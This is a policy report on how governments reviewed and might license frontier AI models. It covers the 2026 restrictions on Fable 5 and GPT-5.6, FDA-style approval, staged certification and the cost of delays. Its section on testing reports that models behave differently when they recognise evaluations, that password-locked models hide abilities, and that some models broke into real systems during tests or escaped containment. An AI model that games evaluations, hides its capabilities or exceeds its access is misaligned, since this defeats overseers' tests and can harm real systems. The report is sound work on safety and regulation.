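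The fix, a new classifier, made the product somewhat worse. Fable's safeguards already blocked many harmless requests because Anthropic had set them to stop anything that looked slightly suspicious. The classifier blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Anthropic has said it will try to reduce these mistakes, but some users may lose more from the classifier than they did from the suspension.

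Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help the testers. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

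### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

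OpenAI agreed to the request, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the norm, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It went along with the request as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the model for longer.

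By then the company had, in its own testing, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to have its models search for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. It had also tested whether GPT-5.6 could break into the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own.

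CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither side has published the tests' scope or results. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. Altman also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

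### Days lost, and what users and rivals did

The table counts days from the start of each restriction to the date on which access returned or began.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | On general release for three days | With selected partners for three days | General release planned for 26 June |
| Restriction | Withdrawn on 12 June | Withdrawn on 12 June | Limited to about 20 companies from 26 June |
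| Access | 1 July | 26 June for over 100 US organisations; later for others | 9 July |
| Days lost | 19 | 14 for the first group, at least 19 for others | 13 |
| What the government tested | Safeguards, before and after the change | Not public | Not public |
| Known changes | New classifier that blocks more requests | None announced | "Many", not described |

These figures exclude any time that reviews added before the planned launch dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had shown their models to officials beforehand, but neither has said whether it would have launched sooner without the reviews.

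Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Fable's customers could go back to an older one or switch to a rival such as GPT-5.5. Some outsiders had access to GPT-5.6 before its release. Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath AI, had been testing it for months. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had used it too, but lost access and complained of going "insane without it".

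Neither company said in its announcements how much revenue or how many customers it lost. Their rivals had little time to benefit. Fable was back eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public, which gave Anthropic a short lead. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of the GPT-5.6 launch, but they had already been trying to catch up, and models take far longer than two weeks to develop.

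The restrictions came after the companies had finished training these models, so they mainly delayed sales and feedback from users. The export controls were an exception because they also barred Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a bar could stop much of the work on a new model at a company whose researchers come from many countries, even if the company never planned to release the model. No account of the episode measures how much research Anthropic lost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a company might not have to cut off Americans too under a future directive.

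### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to go over the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

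Only participating companies may see the details of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In Stern's study, published guidance sped up the approval of later medical devices. Newcomers don't get that help when the framework is secret, because they cannot prepare for tests they know nothing about.

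Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act, asking for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in Lawfare. Conner's analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, lists other unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing affects the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable before its launch.

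### The exemption for open models

Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it does not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a policy aimed at the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies that would probably ignore a voluntary American review. Applying the review only to American open models could leave users with Chinese ones.

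A check before release matters most for open-weight models. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exemption for open-weight models is fairly safe while they remain well below the NSA's threshold, but it becomes dangerous as they approach it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell how close these models are to it.

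The exemption could also redirect some work. A developer with a model near the threshold could legally avoid review by publishing the weights. The largest companies have little reason to do this, because they would be giving away a product that cost a great deal to train. It would appeal more to a company that makes its money elsewhere, such as by selling chips or cloud computing.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

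Adam Conner, who wrote the October analysis in Lawfare, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He sets out the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. But he argues that officials now set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it early, influence when the public can have it, and have shown that they can take a model off the market. He also argues that Anthropic's experience was an implicit threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

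People with very different politics reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official added that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that the June order ruled out compulsory licensing.

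That answer is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos and lifted it after the company had changed its safeguards and made commitments. The June order did not prevent this because its licensing clause left existing export powers in place. The official's answer fits OpenAI better, since there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, although it knew what had just happened to its main rival.

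Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, approval regulation needs both required testing and a veto. In June and July the government used a blocking power against Anthropic and made a request that OpenAI was unlikely to refuse. It did not formally require tests, but both companies cooperated with testing while their models were restricted. The system therefore worked much like approval regulation for these two companies, though without the legal form. Whether it still does depends on what happens under the framework to a company that declines to take part, which is not public.

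Conner worries more about political retaliation. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner argues that an administration with secret rules could hold back a critic's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

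The evidence that retaliation motivated the June directive is mixed. Officials withdrew Fable but left GPT-5.5 alone, although both could apparently produce the same exploit, and they gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. But they lifted the ban in less than three weeks and also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The secrecy means neither explanation can be ruled out, which would be a serious weakness in any licensing system, under any president.

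Some critics are more concerned about competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned at the end of June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Two delays of under three weeks are weak evidence for that, but foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June, the uncertainty had made some people in the industry wish for a return to regulation like President Biden's.

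### How the review compares with premarket approval

The American review has been far quicker than premarket approval (PMA) for medical devices, which takes about ten months on average, but it gives companies much less protection.

| | Premarket approval | Review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Set by law: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
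| Deadline | 180 days by law, though the FDA often takes longer | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; no known limit after that |
| Reasons | The FDA must tell a firm why it refused and what would fix the problem | Anthropic's directive gave no specific details |
| Appeal | Within the FDA or to a federal court | None under the June order |
| Public record | The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each approval | Only what companies choose to release |

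The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which methods work. Chinese officials also keep their test questions private. But a government can hide the questions and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can challenge the result. The Next Web objects that companies cannot evaluate or contest a threshold they are not allowed to see.

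The two systems also differ in what a company gains by cooperating. A device maker that completes PMA has legal permission to sell its product, and the FDA must normally give it notice and a chance to be heard before withdrawing that permission. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but lost the product three days after launch. If passing a test gives a company no security, it has less reason to volunteer for the next one, unless it fears the consequences of refusing.

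Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Conner similarly asks Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, provided the government discloses them and courts can review them. Several bills before Congress would create a more formal system.

### What this implies for frontier models

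Government testers can examine a frontier model and get its safeguards changed within about three weeks, at least when they test for one kind of risk and the developer cooperates. That does not show how long a review of other dangers would take, or whether the changes prevented any harm. A permanent system could keep its test questions secret while adopting the deadlines, written reasons and right of appeal used in premarket approval, which would make delays easier to plan for and political favouritism easier to detect. It would also need to cover open-weight models before they reach the danger threshold, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

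## Proposals to license frontier models in stages

The federal review that began in 2026 covers models nearly ready for release. Under staged approval, a developer would also need permission earlier, for example before training a model or letting its own staff use it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out one of the most detailed designs, adapted mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

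### One model's path to a certificate

Salvador's proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order on AI. No known model had reached that threshold when Salvador wrote, but the largest ones have since. The regulator could also apply the rules to slightly smaller models, particularly those with an unusual design.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
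|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it expects to use | Whether the model needs a certificate |
| Before training | The design, data and schedule, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
| During training | Test results for intermediate versions, and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must satisfy |
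| Before deployment | Final test results and arguments based on them | Whether, where and how anyone may use the model |
| After deployment | Incident reports, repeated tests and notice of changes | Whether the certificate stays valid |

Salvador counts use by the developer's own staff as deployment, so the company would need a certificate before using the finished model in its research. A certificate for staff use alone might have fewer requirements on matters such as bias.

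A board makes the decisions. Its members are independent machine learning experts, senior officials from the regulator and any consultants the board asks for.

To get permission to train, the developer would have to predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with margins of error. If it forecast a score of 40% to 50% on a hacking test halfway through and the model scored 70%, it would have to revise its later forecasts and probably tighten security. If a model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. Developers would have some reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary precautions and forecasting too low would risk a pause.

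Under Salvador's proposal, the regulator would write a list of requirements while the model trains, and the developer would propose a test for each one. The FAA's requirements can be very exact. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador would have the regulator do the same for a model that turned out to have a new kind of ability.

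The developer then runs the tests, using techniques that bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator gets full access to the model, repeats some of the tests without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a certificate that covers fewer uses.

Changing the model before certification means repeating a large share of the tests, but the rules are looser afterwards. A developer that fine-tunes a certified model to fix a safety problem has to tell the regulator, but people can keep using the model while the developer and regulator repeat some of the tests. That would be much quicker than filing a new application, as a device maker does for a significant change to a Class III device.

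Salvador grades 12 practical difficulties and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme needs a lot more work before it could succeed. One is that the threshold goes out of date. The computing power needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months, and the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years. At those rates, the same capability becomes 256 times cheaper (64 × 4) over four years. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028, and its developer would need only a sixty-fourth of the original computing power, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch such models would bring in so many developers that the regulator could not examine each one closely.

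### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Hinton's proposal

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that called for licences. According to Salvador, a developer would have had to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents to keep its licence.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the two senators introduced in September 2025, is weaker. It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill falls short of approval regulation because it sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include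 licensing. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further in a podcast on 6 October 2026. He wants companies to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He pointed out that drug companies spend about a billion dollars on convincing the FDA, and said AI should face at least the same requirement (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that he wants independent experts to assess the evidence and does not think AI development can or should stop. He had just attended a private briefing for American senators, which left him slightly more hopeful, though he noted that those who came were already worried about AI.

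Hinton guesses that the world has a year or two before the situation becomes much worse, which is very little time to build a regulator. Europe adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and still has too few certifiers to apply them on schedule.

### Whether the conditions for approval exist

Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the conditions for approval regulation might not yet exist in AI but could develop. The evidence has since improved on some of these conditions and worsened on others.

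The regulated product is still hard to define because models change so easily. This also makes it harder to learn from experience. Surgeons can pool the results of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but an incident involving one version of a model may be a poor guide to the next. Unlike an abandoned drug, an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole it and used it.

Companies at the frontier are easier to identify, because few can afford the largest training runs and officials already know who they are. The many smaller organisations that adapt open-weight models are not easy to identify, and by late 2026 those models were only months behind the best closed ones.

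The tests are the biggest weakness of these proposals. Before a commercial space launch, the FAA can require that expected casualties not exceed 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that testers tend to study the dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

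Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people 92%. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them. A good result may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

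It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they were not.

Professional evaluators do not fully trust current methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions was low as of July 2026. In October, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability becomes less reassuring as models improve,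 so a regulator that had to certify a much more capable model would need better evidence than METR had.

Regulators also need to know whether a firm ran its tests and reported them honestly. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers with private access can therefore learn much that a public report may not tell them.

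Access may not be enough to detect deliberate cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and gave regulators technical excuses until an employee told them the truth in 2015. Salvador notes that researchers have built "password-locked" language models, which hide their full abilities unless the user enters a password. A dishonest developer could show a regulator only the model's weaker behaviour.

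Even the FDA has trouble getting firms to finish required studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of 85 studies that companies had agreed to carry out after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

Secret internal use of a frontier model is much harder to detect than a training run, which needs a large data centre. A developer could train a model under supervision, copy it and let its engineers use the copy without approval, and outsiders would see no sign of it. Salvador's main remedy is to protect and reward employees who report violations, as American financial regulators do. Those regulators awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

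Governments can enforce limits on companies in their jurisdiction, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. They have much less control over foreign developers and almost none over model weights that people have already downloaded.

### Where to put the gate

Approval required only at release would probably miss the most worrying models, judging by Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). The November article reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest models could be released safely.

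Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An approval rule that covered only release would give companies more reason to do so, because they could avoid review and still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Some of the danger arises before release. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes new internal reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Teams have to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for the next step.

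OpenAI has therefore put its own gates at two of the points where Salvador wants official ones. An official review of the same safety case might add fairly little work for the developer, but it would take the final decision away from a company that loses money by waiting. OpenAI does sometimes decide against its commercial interest. According to IT之家, it shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 over doubts that the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A legal requirement would matter more for a company that was less careful or under more pressure from competitors.

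A regulator cannot test a model at a gate before training, because the model does not exist yet. Developers can forecast its general performance, but particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. The regulator can check whether the data centre is secure enough to prevent theft, which is Salvador's main reason for having the gate. Salvador accepts that a first version of the scheme might omit this gate.

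A regulator can test a model by the time the developer wants its staff to use it, so requiring approval before internal use is the most informative early gate. It is also burdensome for the developer, which may want to use the model immediately to speed up its research.

A standing rule could reduce some of the danger without a separate decision for each model. In October 2026, Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to have no internet access by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). A regulator would then have to judge only the exceptions. The rule would not stop someone from stealing a model, or prevent harm from flawed code that a model writes for staff offline.

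### Why a higher bar leads to more testing

Carpenter and Ezell note that a regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a firm would demand of itself, so the firm tests more. Suppose a developer would be satisfied if fewer than 10% of attempts to misuse its model succeeded, while the regulator requires fewer than 1%. If every misuse attempt in testing fails, the developer needs about 30 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the model meets its own standard, and about 300 to show that it meets the regulator's.

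The same bar can discourage applications. A firm will apply, roughly, only if *q* × *V* > *C*, where *q* is its chance of approval, *V* is the profit from an approved product and *C* is the cost of testing. If testing costs $100 million, the firm needs a better than 20% chance of approval for a model that would make $500 million in profit, and a better than 83% chance for a specialised model that would make $120 million.

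Some of this deterrence is useful. A firm often knows more about its product than the regulator does, and if it suspects its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to pay for an application it expects to fail. But the rule would also deter a firm whose model is safe but has a small market.

Salvador expects most AI developers to be honest with regulators because rivals overtake each model so quickly that developers will soon need another approval. Boeing needed new approvals much less often, which may help explain why it misled the FAA about the 737 MAX, a case that cost it more than $2.5 billion. The incentive could also fail in AI if a developer thought one model would be so valuable that future approvals wouldn't matter.

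*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, focuses more on how the FDA changed the drug industry than on whether to create an "FDA for AI". It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out, by requiring evidence before they could enter the market.

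In 1937, an American company sold a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but never tested whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety for new drugs.

The test that would have saved those patients already existed, but the company had not run it. There may be no reliable test for the worst risks from frontier models, which limits the comparison with AI. An approval rule would give developers a strong reason to invent such a test, but they might not succeed. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and cancer research that the agency did not control.

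### Objections and replies

Strict review may favour large, established companies, as it seems to have done with medical devices. Salvador thinks this problem is easy to solve because anyone training a model above the threshold already has a lot of money, and the government could subsidise newcomers. That is convincing only while the threshold stays high. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with cheaper training, the rules would cover much smaller firms.

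Large companies might also capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. In 2024, industry fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. An AI regulator would also depend on the industry for staff, since Salvador cites figures showing that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. Independent experts on the board would help. But Salvador notes that large, older firms can get faster approvals even without capture, because they apply more often and the regulator knows them better. Rules against lobbying would not remove that advantage.

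Political control is harder to prevent. Both Salvador's example and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill put the reviewers in the Energy Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Staged approval would offer more opportunities for abuse than a single review, because a government that wanted to punish a company could delay its certificate at any of several stages. Giving developers written reasons and a right of appeal, as device makers have, would help, though an appeal could take longer than the model's useful life.

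Delay also harms people. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against regulation, argues that FDA reviewers are too cautious and that AI reviewers would be too. He points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although the number of drugs in testing had risen from about 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. Those figures are weak evidence of excessive caution, because trials can take as long as ten years and many of the extra drugs would not have been ready for a decision.

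Marchand's basic argument is stronger than his figures. People blame a regulator for harm from a product it approved, but rarely notice the benefits they miss when it holds one back. But regulators can become faster with experience. Salvador reports that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Carpenter's earlier solo draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government could try one approval gate and drop it if the drawbacks were too great. The new agency and the firms that benefited from it might resist dropping the gate.

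The most difficult objection is that foreign developers would carry on without review. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules abroad to attract some research and data centres. They add that countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulation gradually became stricter and closer to the American system. That took decades, whereas the gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the scientists who signed the October letter want an international regulator. Such a regulator would answer the objection if the United States and China both joined, but neither has agreed to submit its models to one.

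### What this implies for frontier models

A licence would have to cover internal use to include the models that most worry developers' employees. Tests are not yet good enough for a regulator to certify a highly capable model as safe, so the regulator would do better at first to approve specific limits, such as which systems the model may access and who may use it. It could relax those limits as evidence accumulated. Requiring approval before training is harder to justify for now, except as a check on security.

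## What the cases share, and how long a review would delay a model

The eight cases differ in the stage at which firms needed approval and how long they waited for it, but in almost all of them firms could legally avoid the requirement.

| Case | What was gated | Delay | Who entered or left | Way round | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter FDA review | Sale of established device types | About ten months for full approval, under five for 510(k) | New firms up 600% after moves out of Class III, from a tiny base | Petitioning for a lower class | No clear change for riskier devices, possible gain for low-risk ones |
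| Stents in Europe and the US | Sale, after trials | Ten months longer in the US | Four in five European stents never reached the US | Launching in Europe first | Among new devices generally, more alerts and recalls for those approved first in Europe |
| ASR XL hip | Sale, by comparison with older hips | No clinical trial, so little delay | DePuy entered, then recalled the hip | A chain of predicates | 13% of British patients needed revision within five years |
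| Brain implants | Human trials, then sale | Up to 15 months for Neuralink's first trial, years more before sale | Few firms, with the first product on sale in China | Little, since human trials need permission almost everywhere | Six serious device-related events among 14 BrainGate patients |
| Medical AI | Sale for a medical purpose | Median of 134 days for 510(k) | Over 1,500 devices, none of them generative by the government's count | Making no medical claim | About 6% of devices recalled, little public trial evidence |
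| China's registration | Launch to the public | Three to six months, by one estimate | 1,245 services filed | Internal use, sale abroad or publishing weights | Not measured, and the tests are mostly political and social |
| US review in 2026 | Release | 13 to 19 days | No developer known to have left | Open weights or internal use | New safeguards on Fable 5, effect on harm unknown |
| Staged licensing | Training, internal use and release | Unknown | Untried | Training below the threshold | Untried |

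The 134-day figure comes from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which counted 952 AI devices up to June 2024. Firms took 97.2% of them through the 510(k) route and only four through premarket approval (PMA).

Firms bypassed the official route most often where it was slow or uncertain, as with PMA trials and health chatbots. The table's evidence is weakest on safety. Only Rogers tries to isolate the effect of review itself on safety, and the results differ by class of device.

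### Why frontier models are a harder case

Rogers found that lighter review was safest for old device types, and suggests that the same trade-off appears in aviation, cars, generic drugs and thousands of consumer products. Frontier models are not in use long enough to count as old. A regulator could instead treat a level of capability as mature, and give a light review to any model no more capable than those the public has already used for a year or two without serious harm. Most new models would then avoid a long review, but models at the frontier would still face one.

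A failed hip implant harms the patient who has it. The harm grows with the number of operations, so a pattern of failures can show up in a registry and surgeons can stop using the implant. A model can harm people who have never used it, and one successful attack made with its help on a power grid or a hospital network could affect millions before any pattern appeared.

Doctors also act as a second check, since many evidently wait for evidence before using an approved device. Thomas Hwang, who led the BMJ study of safety alerts, told TCTMD that even in Europe, devices approved before a clinical trial are hardly used. That is an overstatement for stents, since those sold only in Europe made up 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Nobody plays the doctor's role for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people can open on the day of its release.

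Device regulators usually know what to measure. A trial can count blocked arteries or repeat operations, and even the ASR's unexpected flaw showed up in data that registries were already collecting. Some of the most serious possible failures of frontier models have never happened, so nobody yet knows how much evidence a longer review would produce.

The last difference is that nobody can recall model weights once they are published, because others may have copied them, whereas DePuy could recall its hip implant. The reported American exemption for open-weight models therefore excludes from review the products for which review before release matters most.

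### If work on the next model continues

How much a delay matters depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, it found that the best score had risen at a roughly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Fable 5 scored 162 the following June.

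The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose every developer must wait a time *L* between finishing a model and releasing it, but carries on working on the next one. Releases shift by *L*, and the rate of progress, *g*, stays the same. The best public model is then behind where it would have been by

lag = *g* × *L*

With *g* at 14 points a year, a 30-day review would delay about 1.2 points of progress. That is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about three points either way for Fable 5. Kadakia and colleagues put the FDA's median review time for high-risk devices at 0.96 years. A review that long would delay about 13 points of progress.

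Actual release dates show what 13 points means. On 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, a 30-day review would have left the public with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point below Fable 5 on the index. A 0.96-year review would have left the public with o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a year earlier and which scored 15 points below Fable 5.

The formula assumes that review delays every company equally. When the government restricts only one company, the public still has other companies' models. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so by this measure holding it back for 13 days did not lower the public frontier.

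It also assumes that developers submit every model. From December 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI released a stronger or updated flagship every seven or eight weeks on average. If it had submitted each one for an 11.5-month review, six or seven would have been waiting at once. It would more likely submit perhaps one a year. The public model would then be 13 points behind on the day of its approval and about 27 points behind when the next one was approved.

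A review of fixed length delays more progress when AI is improving faster. Epoch found that the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year before reasoning models. At that rate, an FDA-length review would have delayed about 6 points of progress instead of 13. A deadline that seems reasonable when a law passes could therefore delay much more progress a few years later.

### If the next model has to wait

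Now suppose a developer cannot start on the next model until the regulator approves the current one. A development cycle of *T* months becomes *T* + *L*, and progress falls to this share of its former rate:

*T* / (*T* + *L*)

For a four-month cycle, a one-month review leaves 4/5, or 80%. An 11.5-month review leaves 4/15.5, or about 26%.

The next table applies both assumptions to delays from several of the cases, and also includes a delay that a company chose. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed its newest model in November to give researchers time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

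| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Points behind, if work continues | Share of former progress, if work waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | The hold on GPT-5.6 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 30 days | Longest government access before trusted partners, under the June order | 1.2 | 80% |
| Six weeks | Anthropic's own postponement | 1.6 | 74% |
| Three to six months | Estimate for a full filing in China | 3.5 to 7 | 57% to 40% |
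| 11.5 months | Median FDA review of high-risk devices | 13 | 26% |
| 19 to 22 months | Average European device certification, from an industry survey | 22 to 26 | 17% to 15% |

Results under the two assumptions diverge further every year. If work continues, a one-month review leaves the public 1.2 points behind after one year and after three. If work waits, the gap after three years is more than 8 points. With an 11.5-month review, the three-year gap is 13 points if work continues and about 31 if it waits.

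Even so, 80% of 14 points a year is about 11, well above the 6 points a year before reasoning models. At 26%, progress would be under 4 points a year.

The four-month cycle is a guess. The losses would be larger with OpenAI's recent interval of seven or eight weeks. A one-month review would then leave 64% of the former rate, and an 11.5-month review would leave 13%. But a developer that had to stop after every model would probably make fewer, bigger steps. If it stretched its cycle to a year, the 11.5-month review would leave about half the former rate, provided a year's work on one model achieved as much as a year spent on several.

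### Which assumption is more realistic

If a rule covers only release, it is much more realistic to assume that work continues during a review, because large companies already work on several models at a time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, according to Epoch's data, the day before Fable 5 returned from its 19-day suspension. The suspension evidently did not stop the company's other work, but it was too short to tell us what a long one would do.

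A company is more likely to pause its research during a review if the law requires permission before training or internal use, or if the company is a start-up that needs income from its first model to pay for its second. The same release rule could therefore slow a small company's research but only delay a large company's products.

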